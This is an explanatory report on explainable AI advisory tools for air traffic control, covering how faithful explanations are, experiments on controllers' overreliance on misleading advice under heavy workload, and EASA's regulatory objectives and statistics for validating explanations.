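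Experts will disagree about which aircraft are relevant. Kumbhar and colleagues note that en-route controllers aim for anything from 5 to 10 nautical miles of separation, depending on the traffic, and look further ahead when it is quiet. An aircraft that will pass at 7 miles can therefore be relevant to one controller and not to another. Repeated conflicts in the MAHALO research showed that individual controllers aren't always consistent either, so it would help to show each expert some of the pictures twice.

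This disagreement sets a practical ceiling on the score. Suppose one expert lists A, B and E, another only A and B, and a third A, B, D and E. To compare two experts, neither of whom has the official answer, omissions and false alarms should count equally:

agreement = 2 × matches / (length of one list + length of the other)

The three pairs of experts score 0.80, 0.86 and 0.67, an average of 0.77. The agent's list of A, B, C and D averages 0.66 against the same three experts. That is 0.11 below the experts' agreement with one another, compared with 0.34 below a perfect score. The experts' agreement isn't a strict upper limit, because an agent that flagged A, B and E, the aircraft most of them chose, would average 0.89. That score would mean only that the agent was closer to the consensus than individual experts are, not that it understood the traffic better.

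### When agreement hides a bad reason

The main objection to this method is that agreement with experts measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Suppose a filter like Kumbhar's, which uses only traffic data, supplied the explanations for the program that turns every eastbound aircraft right. When C is on the left, the filter flags C and the experts list C, so the explanation gets perfect precision and recall. A faithful display would flag no aircraft, because none affected the turn, and would get zero recall. A developer who chose between the two displays by their scores would pick the misleading one.

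An agent can also give a correct list and still make a bad decision. In the example of the climbing aircraft, both the agent and the experts would list B as relevant to A, but the agent's instruction would not be fail-safe. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case about an imagined Bluebird trial, raises a similar concern about learned agents. If developers reward an agent for the wrong priorities, it will be consistently wrong, and explanations alone may not reveal the problem.

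The reply is that disagreement with experts is valuable when the display is faithful. Hawk lost the controllers' agreement over TomJet because the display showed an aircraft that Hawk really did treat as a risk. If the developers had hidden every circle that controllers were likely to question, Hawk would have looked better and its excessive caution would have been harder to find. Developers should therefore test a display for faithfulness before they ask experts to score it, since the same score means different things depending on the result:

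| | Experts agree with the list | Experts disagree with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Display is faithful | The agent considers the right traffic | The agent may be at fault, or the experts have missed something |
| Display is not faithful | The list is convincing but may hide a bad reason | The display is wrong, and the agent may or may not be |

This reply is convincing for a program like the one that turns right, since deleting C would show that the filter's explanation was false before any expert saw it. It is only partly convincing for agents such as Falcon. Falcon's list accurately shows which aircraft it planned for together, but some of them may not have affected the result. To find out, developers would have to remove each aircraft in turn and have Falcon plan again.

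The reply also doesn't cover the climbing aircraft, for which the list is both faithful and correct. Experts therefore have to judge the instruction as well as the list, as the controllers did with AKK8. The Basic course provides a standard for this, and its assessor noticed when separation was not ensured. If an agent gets a high score for its list but a low safety grade, it is considering the right traffic but handling it badly, and knowing this helps its developers find the problem.

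The experts may also be wrong. If they all overlook aircraft D, an agent that flags it loses points for what would have been its most useful warning. One solution is to show the experts the agent's list after they have written their own and let them reconsider. If they then accept D, it can count as a discovery. The developers should still keep the original score, because some experts may change their minds only because the agent's answer sounds confident.

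These checks depend on experts whose skills are current. Controllers in Britain must work at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified for their sector, and Procter and Rouncefield warn that those who mainly supervise an agent could lose their skills. Such controllers might also become worse at judging its explanations, which would make their agreement with the agent weaker evidence that it was right.

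## Misleading explanations under high workload: the experiments

An experiment can reveal overreliance only if some of the advice is bad. The trials of explanations at Alicante, in MAHALO and in ARTIMATION included no deliberately bad advice. They did not test the most worrying case, in which a busy controller receives bad advice with a convincing explanation.

No published experiment seems to have tested how misleading explanations affect controllers under high workload. Researchers have given controllers unreliable aids, mostly without studying explanations. They have given misleading explanations to medical students and other volunteers who had no other task, and they have studied heavy workload without trying to mislead anyone. The results make it plausible that a misleading explanation would harm a busy controller's decisions, but the argument rests partly on inference.

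### Controllers with aids that fail

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of free flight, a concept in which pilots share decisions that controllers now make. When the controllers had a reliable aid to help with conflicts between aircraft, they performed better and had a lower workload than without it. When the aid was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict less well than with no aid, probably because they had stopped looking for conflicts that they expected the aid to find.

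*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) also studied conflict detection, in traffic where some aircraft manoeuvred freely. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand. When the aid was imperfect, their performance fell significantly, even though they were more confident that they could manage without it than they had been when it was reliable. Aids that missed conflicts seemed to do more harm than aids that raised false alarms, but the difference was marginal. The tower staff who reviewed the Alicante assistant had expected false alarms to be worse. The two views are compatible, because a false alarm at Alicante changes the landing order on the display, while a false conflict warning mainly wastes time.

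An aid that recommends solutions produced more encouraging results. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2016) divided 24 participants between medium and high traffic. Each worked without an aid, with a reliable aid, and with an unreliable aid whose advice left either a short or a long time before a secondary conflict. Even the unreliable aid improved performance and reduced workload at both traffic levels. Participants trusted the unreliable aid less than the reliable one but depended on it just as much.

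These findings can all be true, because average performance may improve while performance on the aid's failures gets worse. Suppose a controller alone resolves 90 per cent of conflicts correctly, or 18 out of 20. An aid gives good advice on 18 of the 20, and the controller using it resolves all 18 and one of the other two. The total rises from 18 to 19, but the success rate on the two conflicts where the aid failed falls from 90 to 50 per cent.

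Trapsilawati and colleagues add that such an aid helps only above a certain level of reliability. In a summary of earlier research, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) puts the threshold for diagnostic aids at about 75 per cent and warns that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it. A controller's own judgement is usually far more reliable than that, so an aid would probably need to be well above 75 per cent to be worth following.

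### When the explanation misleads

Medical experiments have separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students 15 cases each, with five possible drugs per case. The students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was right 73 per cent of the time, and could move their points. Some also saw the model's explanations.

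The reasons raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The students became more certain of their answers even when the advice was wrong. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to the model's fluency. People who are guessing tend to hesitate or hedge, but the model wrote equally persuasive reasons for good and bad advice, and the students took persuasiveness as a sign that the advice was right. Among students who were relatively competent but unsure of themselves, accuracy fell by 12.4 points when explained advice was wrong.

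In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Controllers have more experience than these students, which may protect them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study that compared physicians with laypeople. With explanations, laypeople's diagnostic accuracy rose by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and fell by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports that the explanations often raised people's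 confidence in the wrong answer, although the researchers had deliberately made some of the explanations poor.

Experts can still follow bad advice, though. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a chatbot with deliberate errors in its suggestions reasoned significantly worse than those whose chatbot was free of errors. The trial did not separate the advice from its explanation, so it does not show whether the explanations persuaded them.

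An explanation may also matter less than whether a machine gives advice at all. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of health claims, advice with a bad explanation changed people's beliefs as much as advice with no explanation. Good explanations were more persuasive, but receiving any advice had a much larger effect than the quality of the explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments with similar results. People with access to AI advice almost never declined to answer, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without the AI but got fewer right.

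For controllers, the equivalent of "I don't know" is a cautious instruction that gives them more time, such as stopping a climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. If advice makes controllers less likely to give such instructions, they will lose one of their best protections against a bad advisory, but nobody seems to have tested whether advice has this effect.

A false explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style. One group had no help, one received only the program's answers, and the others received answers with either correct or incorrect explanations. People who had seen incorrect explanations for correct answers learned a false rule and did worse, both while using the program and afterwards, when they classified buildings alone.

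The same could happen with the landing order in which the heavy aircraft goes last. A trainee who is taught that this order protects the other aircraft from its wake will accept a correct sequence for the wrong reason. When the assistant is out of service, the trainee may delay a heavy aircraft for no benefit. Controllers and researchers have both suggested reserving detailed explanations for training, but a false explanation could do the most lasting damage there.

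### Less time to check

*Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing explanations and workload together. The researchers analysed the decisions of 34 people who had to recognise objects in noisy photographs. Participants had six seconds to pick one of four answers, then saw a program's answer and had another six seconds to decide again. The program was right 80 per cent of the time. In half the trials, a heat map marked the part of the picture that had influenced the program. The researchers used the same two brain rhythms as ARTIMATION to class each decision as made under low or high workload.

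At high workload, people's odds of rejecting wrong advice were about a tenth of those at low workload (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). Someone who rejects 80 per cent of wrong advice at low workload would reject about 29 per cent at high workload. People did not accept significantly more right advice, so they had become worse at telling when to follow the program, not just more willing to follow it.

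The heat maps made no significant difference at either level of workload. Zhang and colleagues point out that a heat map often highlights a sensible part of the picture even when the program has named the wrong object. However, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The odds ratio for the interaction between heat maps and workload was 0.49, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.37, which includes a large effect. The paper prints identical figures for the heat maps' effect on rejecting wrong advice and on accepting right advice, so one set is probably a copying error.

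Workload in this experiment came from how hard the pictures were to identify. People who can't tell whether a blur is a chair or a bottle have no answer of their own to defend. A busy controller's situation is different, because the controller usually knows how to solve the conflict but has too little time.

*The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025) came closer to that situation. Thirty people managed simulated drones while doing several tasks at once, one of which had AI alerts with simple explanations. As workload rose, they relied more on the alerts and verified fewer of them, although many were false. How often they used the explanations depended on the task's priority, not on workload.

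Time pressure had a smaller effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology. It measured the weight people gave to the advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate, and 1 means adopting it. Time pressure raised the average weight from 0.48 to 0.54 among 28 people (p = .017). At these averages, someone whose first estimate was 40 and who saw an AI estimate of 60 would give a final answer of about 49.6 without time pressure and 50.8 with it. People who felt more confident while using the AI also tended to rely on it more, which is a concern if explanations raise confidence regardless of whether the advice is right.

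*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical services, summarises earlier findings that people rely more on AI suggestions when they have had little time to look at the situation first. Having enough time after receiving the advice also helps them evaluate it. A controller who has been watching two aircraft converge therefore has an advantage over one who first notices them when the advisory appears.

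### A true reason and a missing aircraft

These results suggest how a misleading explanation could cause an accident. A busy controller checks less of the traffic, and a fluent explanation makes the advice seem competent enough to need less checking. The explanation also directs the controller's remaining checks towards the aircraft it mentions.

For example, the program that turns every eastbound aircraft right might advise A to turn right to avoid B, while a separate program adds the message "C blocks the left turn." The message is true, but A's new heading will bring it too close to aircraft D. If there are five aircraft nearby besides A and B, including C and D, and the controller has time to check two of them, a controller who picks two at random will check D 40 per cent of the time. A controller who checks C because of the message has one check left for the other four aircraft, and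 if that one is picked at random, will check D 25 per cent of the time. A controller who confirms the message and stops there will not check D at all.

Before turning an aircraft right, experienced controllers would normally look to the right rather than check aircraft at random, so they would find D. The message could therefore do more harm to them than to novices, because it might replace a better search than a novice would make.

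The evidence for the three steps is uneven. Image, drone and pathology experiments show that people rely more on AI under high workload, but none tested controllers. Medical students took fluent reasons as a sign of good advice, but they had no competing task, and the physicians described by Columbia DBMI resisted. The shift of attention from D to C is an inference. *Augmented Visual Feedback* (2020) warns that people given a displayed solution may follow it without checking the rest of the task, for example when sensor data are missing, but that warning is not a measurement of where controllers look.

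Whether high workload makes a misleading explanation more harmful is also uncertain. Controllers may not read it, and in the interviews they wanted to be able to switch explanations off. Bad advice would still be dangerous if they didn't read the explanation, but the explanation would not mislead them. The risk seems greatest for explanations short enough to take in at a glance, which are the kind controllers have asked for.

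*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) identifies a similar hazard for an imaginary runway-scheduling adviser. A controller may not understand its recommendation in time but use it anyway. The example was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. Leaving busy controllers without advice also has risks, as this incident illustrates.

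### When an explanation exposes the error

Some experiments have found that explanations reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Spitzer and colleagues, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, and that an explanation helps if it makes checking easier. The task in the Vasconcelos experiments was solving mazes, where following a given route takes much less effort than finding one. According to the title of a 2024 paper cited in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), explanations that highlight the important features reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones, because "you can only verify when you know the answer".

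*AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which causal explanations helped people recognise that the AI was wrong. People were also more likely to question a decision when a picture and a text gave conflicting explanations. If the picture and the text were both wrong, they could doubly mislead people.

A controller can check "C blocks the left turn" as easily as a passing distance, but checking it doesn't help because the statement is true and the error is in something the message leaves out. An explanation that is easy to check therefore protects the controller only if it includes a claim that would be false when the advice is bad.

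"Nearest aircraft on the new heading: D, 3 miles" would be better. It describes the main danger of the advised turn instead of a reason to avoid the other turn, and the controller can see immediately that 3 miles is too close. The software would have to calculate the distance from the traffic data, independently of the program that chose the heading. Software that can do this should also withhold any advisory that would bring aircraft closer than the separation minimum, but the message would still help when the distance is legal and the controller wants more room.

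### How acceptance can improve while errors rise

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the balance between these effects matters. Suppose the program's advice is correct 95 per cent of the time and the controller's own solution is correct 97 per cent of the time. Without an explanation, the controller accepts 85 per cent of correct advice and rejects 70 per cent of wrong advice. With an explanation, the controller accepts 95 per cent of correct advice but rejects only 50 per cent of wrong advice. An error here means a solution the controller should not have used, which need not lead to a loss of separation.

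Let p be the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice the controller accepts, r the share of wrong advice the controller rejects, and q the share of the controller's own solutions that are wrong. The error rate is then

E = (1 − p)(1 − r) + q[p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r]

The first term counts wrong advice that the controller accepts. The second counts mistakes in the solutions the controller uses instead of rejected advice.

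| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all advice accepted | 82.3% | 92.8% |
| Errors from accepting wrong advice | 1.50% | 2.50% |
| Errors in the controller's own solutions | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Total errors | 2.03% | 2.72% |

In 1,000 decisions, the explanation adds about seven errors, while acceptance rises by more than ten percentage points.

The increase in errors comes from wrong advice, even though wrong advice is rare. Accepting wrong advice nearly always causes an error, whereas accepting right advice rarely prevents one, because the controller's own solution would have been right 97 per cent of the time. With these figures, a 10-point rise in accepting right advice offsets a fall of only about 6 points in rejecting wrong advice.

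With the explained advice in the table, the controller still makes fewer errors than the 3 per cent made working alone. But the calculation assumes that a controller is no more likely to make a mistake when the program does. In practice, difficult traffic may cause both to make mistakes. Suppose the controller working alone is still wrong 3 per cent of the time overall, but 20 per cent of the time when the program's advice is wrong. The error rate is then 2.5 per cent with unexplained advice and 3.1 per cent with explained advice, which is slightly worse than having no program.

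The result also depends on how often the controller is wrong without advice. If more than about 9.5 per cent of the controller's own solutions were wrong, the explanation in the first calculation would reduce errors. This helps to explain the results of Khanna and colleagues, whose students answered only 61.7 per cent of questions correctly in an initial test. The model was right 73 per cent of the time, so the students were usually better off accepting more of its advice, and explanations raised their accuracy by 3.3 percentage points overall. People who are right 97 per cent of the time would not get that benefit. Heavy workload could raise a controller's own error rate, which would make it more sensible to accept advice, but it also seems to make people less able to reject bad advice.

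Measured effects can be much smaller than the ones assumed here. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which was not a significant change. With these changes and the same 95 and 97 per cent, the calculated error rate stays almost the same. The true change in rejection of wrong advice could be roughly anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4, so errors could go up or down by about 0.3 percentage points. The experiment gives no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

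### Countermeasures and the time they take

One remedy is to let people decide before they see the advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, from MIT's institute for medical engineering (IMES), reports on the same study of laypeople and physicians as Columbia. In that study, people deferred more to the AI if they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. But deciding first isn't enough, because participants in the photograph experiment always did so and still overrelied heavily on the advice at high workload.

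It also doubled the time for each decision in that experiment, from 6 seconds to 12. In the earlier example of the crossing aircraft, waiting another 6 seconds reduces the separation from a 15-degree turn by only about 0.15 nautical miles, and waiting 30 seconds reduces it by about 0.75. The delay probably matters more for the other aircraft, which the controller isn't watching in the meantime.

Designers can also interrupt people with a prompt to think before they accept a machine's advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research in which such measures reduced overreliance, although users liked them less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several versions for AI-assisted writing and found no significant difference in cognitive load between them (p = .39). Writers have time to stop and think, so this result is weak evidence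 about whether a controller could do the same.

More thinking time doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), where people made diagnoses with AI support, higher stakes made them take longer. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were better at rejecting wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice. In the high-stakes group, taking longer was barely linked to rejecting wrong advice. A compulsory delay might therefore slow a controller down without making bad advice easier to spot.

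Explanations of wrong advice did more harm to the medical students' accuracy when the AI displayed its uncertainty. They lowered accuracy by 3.1 points when the AI recommended one drug and by 6.6 points when it gave probabilities for two. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities created doubt, which the explanation then resolved in favour of the wrong drug. They recommend showing explanations selectively, for instance only when the AI is highly confident, but they calculated the benefit from their data and did not test the policy. It could fail with the program that turns eastbound aircraft right, because the program might be most confident about those turns.

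The evidence for feedback is stronger. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned how far to rely on an adviser only when they were told the right answers. Without this feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Controllers seldom get such feedback on a heading they have accepted, so it has to come from replays or from simulator sessions that include bad advice. Such sessions require hours away from the radar but do not slow live decisions.

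Another measure that takes no time at the radar is to teach people beforehand where the program fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave 225 participants descriptions of how an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. The tasks were detecting fake reviews and classifying satellite images and birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people spot the AI's mistakes and rely on it more where it was better than they were. A controller could learn before a shift that the program "turns eastbound aircraft right, even towards traffic." The developers would first have to discover this by changing the traffic and rerunning the program.

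The countermeasure with the most direct evidence in air traffic control is a vertical situation display, which shows the altitudes of aircraft from the side. *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combined it with an aid that recommended solutions to conflicts. The aid improved performance by 13.7 per cent and cut workload by 46.4 per cent compared with working by hand. When the aid first failed, the display offset 30 per cent of the loss in performance by improving awareness of traffic. *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017) found that the aid and the display benefited both novices and professional controllers, at different traffic levels and even when the aid was imperfect.

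The display also reduced workload in the 2021 study, although most of the loss at the first failure remained. The display shows the traffic, not the program's reasons, so if D's altitude is part of the problem, the controller can see D there even when the explanation mentions only C.

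## What regulators ask for: the European rules on explainability

A company selling a vectoring aid to a European control centre would have to convince a regulator as well as the controllers. Europe has no binding rule yet on how good the aid's explanations must be. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper's 19 objectives on explainability cover many of the concerns controllers raised in interviews, such as the length and timing of explanations. One objective requires explanations to be valid, but EASA doesn't suggest how to prove that they are.

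### Controllers, developers and investigators

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people information "on how an AI/ML application produces its results". The information must be understandable, reliable and relevant, with suitable detail and timing. The definition seems to require that an explanation be faithful to how the application reached its result, so a message that only describes the traffic accurately would not be enough.

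EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. Operational explainability is for the people using the system, including controllers and their supervisors. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need much more detail to find a model's biases and limits. EASA puts saliency maps and local approximation methods, which include LIME, mainly in the second category, although developers may reuse them for controllers.

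Some objectives for the second audience concern warnings and records. The system should estimate its confidence in each output and detect when its inputs fall outside the conditions it was designed for. For example, a vectoring aid trained on one sector's usual traffic should detect an unfamiliar route structure. The provider also has to record enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and possibly the controller's radio calls and workstation actions. Such records would matter for an assistant like the one at Alicante, where doing nothing counts as accepting a new runway order.

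### From assistance to teaming

How much explanation EASA expects depends on how much authority the software has.

| Level | Who decides and acts | EASA's example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The user, with better information | Checking the intermediate levels of a climb | Nothing beyond existing design practice |
| 1B | The user, with help in choosing | A better final approach sequence in an arrival manager | Enough to support the decision |
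| 2A | The software may decide and act on set tasks, under the user's full oversight | Conflict detection and resolution | Enough to cooperate |
| 2B | User and software share a goal and reallocate tasks as they go | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate |
| 3A | The software, unless the user overrides it | One person managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | The software alone | Fully autonomous sector control | None, as there is no user |

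In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for software that processes information without interacting directly with a user or influencing a decision.

A vectoring aid could fall under 1B or 2A. At Level 1 the user carries out every action, so the aid is at 1B if the controller reads an advised heading and radios it to the pilot, even though EASA gives conflict resolution as an example of 2A. If the "accept" button also sends the heading to the aircraft, the software carries out the action and the aid moves to 2A. The CODA assistant would change level with its mode, since it only informs the controller in the first mode but takes over tasks in the third.

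The 2024 paper covers only supervised learning and, in less depth, unsupervised learning. It therefore applies to the landing-time model at Alicante, but not to MAHALO's optimised advisories, which came from reinforcement learning, or to the hand-written rules of Bluebird's Hawk. EASA also said it would not at first accept learned components at the two most demanding of the four software assurance levels in air traffic management. For now, that would rule out a learned model in any vectoring aid that a safety assessment put at one of those levels.

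### Relevance, detail, timing and validity

EASA considers an explanation relevant if the person receiving it can use it to judge whether the decision is appropriate. The explanation might include the software's goal, the traffic it considered or the trade-off it made. The message proposed earlier for the heavy aircraft H, which gave the runway time saved and the disadvantage to H, would meet this objective, but Alicante's "Expected time to use the runway" probably wouldn't.

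The right level of detail depends on the user's expertise, the urgency of the situation and their trust in the system. EASA suggests that people with little trust may ask for more information, but the interviews with eight controllers suggested the opposite. EASA also wants users to be able to adjust the level of detail where the system allows it, which fits the controllers' wish to switch explanations off.

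EASA's advice on when to explain is hard to apply to a recommended heading. EASA says that the more an explanation concerns short-term tactics, the more it should come before the action, but it sees no benefit in explaining in real time when the situation is time-critical. A recommended turn for two converging aircraft is both tactical and urgent. The best compromise is probably to give a few words before the decision and the rest on request or after the shift, which is what controllers asked for. EASA also counts what users learn in training as a form of explainability, which it calls "latent explainability". An example would be warning controllers in advance that a program tends to turn eastbound aircraft right.

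The objective on validity, EXP-17, is a single sentence requiring the applicant, meaning the organisation seeking approval, to ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid. EASA describes how an applicant might comply with the objectives on relevance, detail and timing, but not with EXP-17. This is a serious gap, because a false explanation can be clear, brief, well timed and apparently relevant. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) similarly complains that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting the framework's objectives more generally.

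### What is binding and what is still a draft

| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 on air traffic services | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | Binding, but works through aviation rules |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance |
| Proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Draft |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance |

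Under Regulation 2017/373, a provider must assess the safety of any change to its equipment, procedures or people, so it can't install a vectoring aid without considering the controllers who will use it. But EASA acknowledges that the regulation has no human-factors requirements for the design of equipment. Applicants can use EASA's 2024 objectives to prepare for approval, and EASA may refer to them in individual projects, but it describes them as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

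EASA then published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 for a three-month consultation. EASA's consultation page describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. These are general, and a second proposal has to connect them to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the rules on controllers' licences, air traffic services and ground equipment among those to be amended. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but EASA did not mention one when it listed its recent work in September 2026.

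EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, so the guidance would cover many of the vectoring programs in recent research.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to air traffic systems only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. The requirements include transparency and human oversight, and the article on oversight mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show EASA moving overreliance from the ethics objectives in its own framework to the human factors objectives.

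The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and also changes the basic aviation regulation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new deadlines for high-risk systems as December 2027 and August 2028. These are not necessarily the deadlines for a vectoring aid, because its detailed duties will come from aviation rules that are still unfinished.

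Britain kept Regulation 2017/373 in its own law after leaving the EU, but the AI Act does not apply there. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's 2024 AI principles include transparency and explainability, but in much more general terms than EASA's objectives. In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap concentrates on assuring the safety of AI within existing approval processes, and distinguishes models that are fixed before use from those that keep learning. The FAA both regulates US air traffic control and runs most of it.

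### Evidence that a vectoring explanation is valid

Since EASA has not said how to satisfy EXP-17, an applicant would have to propose its own evidence. Suppose a vectoring aid displays "A right 15 degrees. Left turn too close to C. Nearest aircraft on new heading: D, 8 miles." This explanation is valid only if both statements about the traffic are true and C influenced the choice of direction. A reasonable validation programme would have four stages, with the pass marks set before the first stage begins.

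The developers would start with model tests, which need no controllers. They would check in many separate conflicts whether the preference for a right turn weakens or disappears without C. EASA's proposal rules out learning during operation, according to Halldale's trade press article *Navigating the Runway*. This makes the tests more useful, because their results hold until the next update.

In the next step, expert scoring, controllers who have not seen the aid's answer would list the relevant aircraft, then judge whether the advised turn keeps aircraft A separated if the pilot responds late.

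The third stage is a simulation at peak traffic in which some advisories are deliberately wrong. Some controllers would work without the aid, others with its advice alone, and others with advice and explanations. The wrong advisories should carry explanations the real software could produce, such as a true statement about C when the danger is D. The researchers would measure how often controllers accept wrong advice and reject right advice, and how long they take. They would also check whether controllers miss anything elsewhere in the sector, because a controller might catch every wrong heading by neglecting the other traffic.

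It is hard to decide how many advisories should be wrong. If a quarter are wrong, controllers will soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. If one in 50 is wrong and each controller receives 20 advisories an hour, collecting 300 responses to wrong advice takes 750 controller-hours. If one in ten is wrong, it takes 150 controller-hours, which is more practical, but errors are still far more common than they should be in service.

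Once the aid is in service, the provider would replay a sample of advisories, including accepted ones, from the recordings EASA requires, and repeat the model tests on that sample. The acceptance rate alone would be a poor guide, as it was in the MAHALO trials. The provider should also have a procedure for withdrawing the aid when traffic falls outside the conditions it was designed for, and should teach controllers that procedure.

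### What 300 trials without a mistake can prove

Suppose the simulation goes perfectly, and controllers reject all 300 wrong advisories. If the true chance of accepting one is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest p that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore still be about 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so it would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake to get below 0.1 per cent. If controllers accept one of the 300 wrong advisories, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

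Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how often the software is wrong. If one advisory in 1,000 is wrong and controllers accept 1 per cent of those, they will accept a wrong one once in every 100,000 advisories. A centre that issues 500 advisories a day would see this happen about once every 200 days.

The trials are unlikely to be independent, though, because few studies can recruit 300 controllers. If 15 controllers each face 20 wrong advisories, a careful controller will probably catch most of them and a trusting one may miss several. A standard correction estimates how many independent trials the data are worth:

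effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

Here n is the total number of trials, m the number per controller and c the correlation between the responses of the same controller.

| Correlation | Effective trials | Highest plausible acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

The last row is an extreme case. Suppose one controller in six always accepts a certain kind of wrong advice and the rest never do. A random group of 15 would include none of the vulnerable controllers about one time in 15, and the trial would then show no mistakes although the true rate is 17 per cent. Adding more trials with the same people would not help. Researchers also could not estimate the correlation from a perfect result, because everyone responded identically, so they would have to take it from another study. Reusing a few traffic scenarios causes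 the same problem, since 300 responses to ten scenarios are weak evidence of how controllers would respond to an eleventh.

Small studies are much better at detecting large problems than small ones. If controllers accept 30 per cent of wrong advisories without an explanation and 50 per cent with one, about 90 independent trials per display would give a four in five chance of detecting the difference. A study of that size could well be enough to reject a harmful explanation, but not to show that the aid is safe.

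### Requiring explanations or requiring performance

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants regulators to exclude "black box" systems from safety-critical uses, including air traffic control. Halldale quotes its argument that people must be able to scrutinise how such systems work, both when they fail and to improve them. The trial-size calculation supports this position better than an appeal to trust does. Performance tests can't rule out rare failures, but examining the program's reasons may reveal a bad rule before it causes one. The program that turns eastbound aircraft right, for example, could perform well for years in a sector where right turns are nearly always safe.

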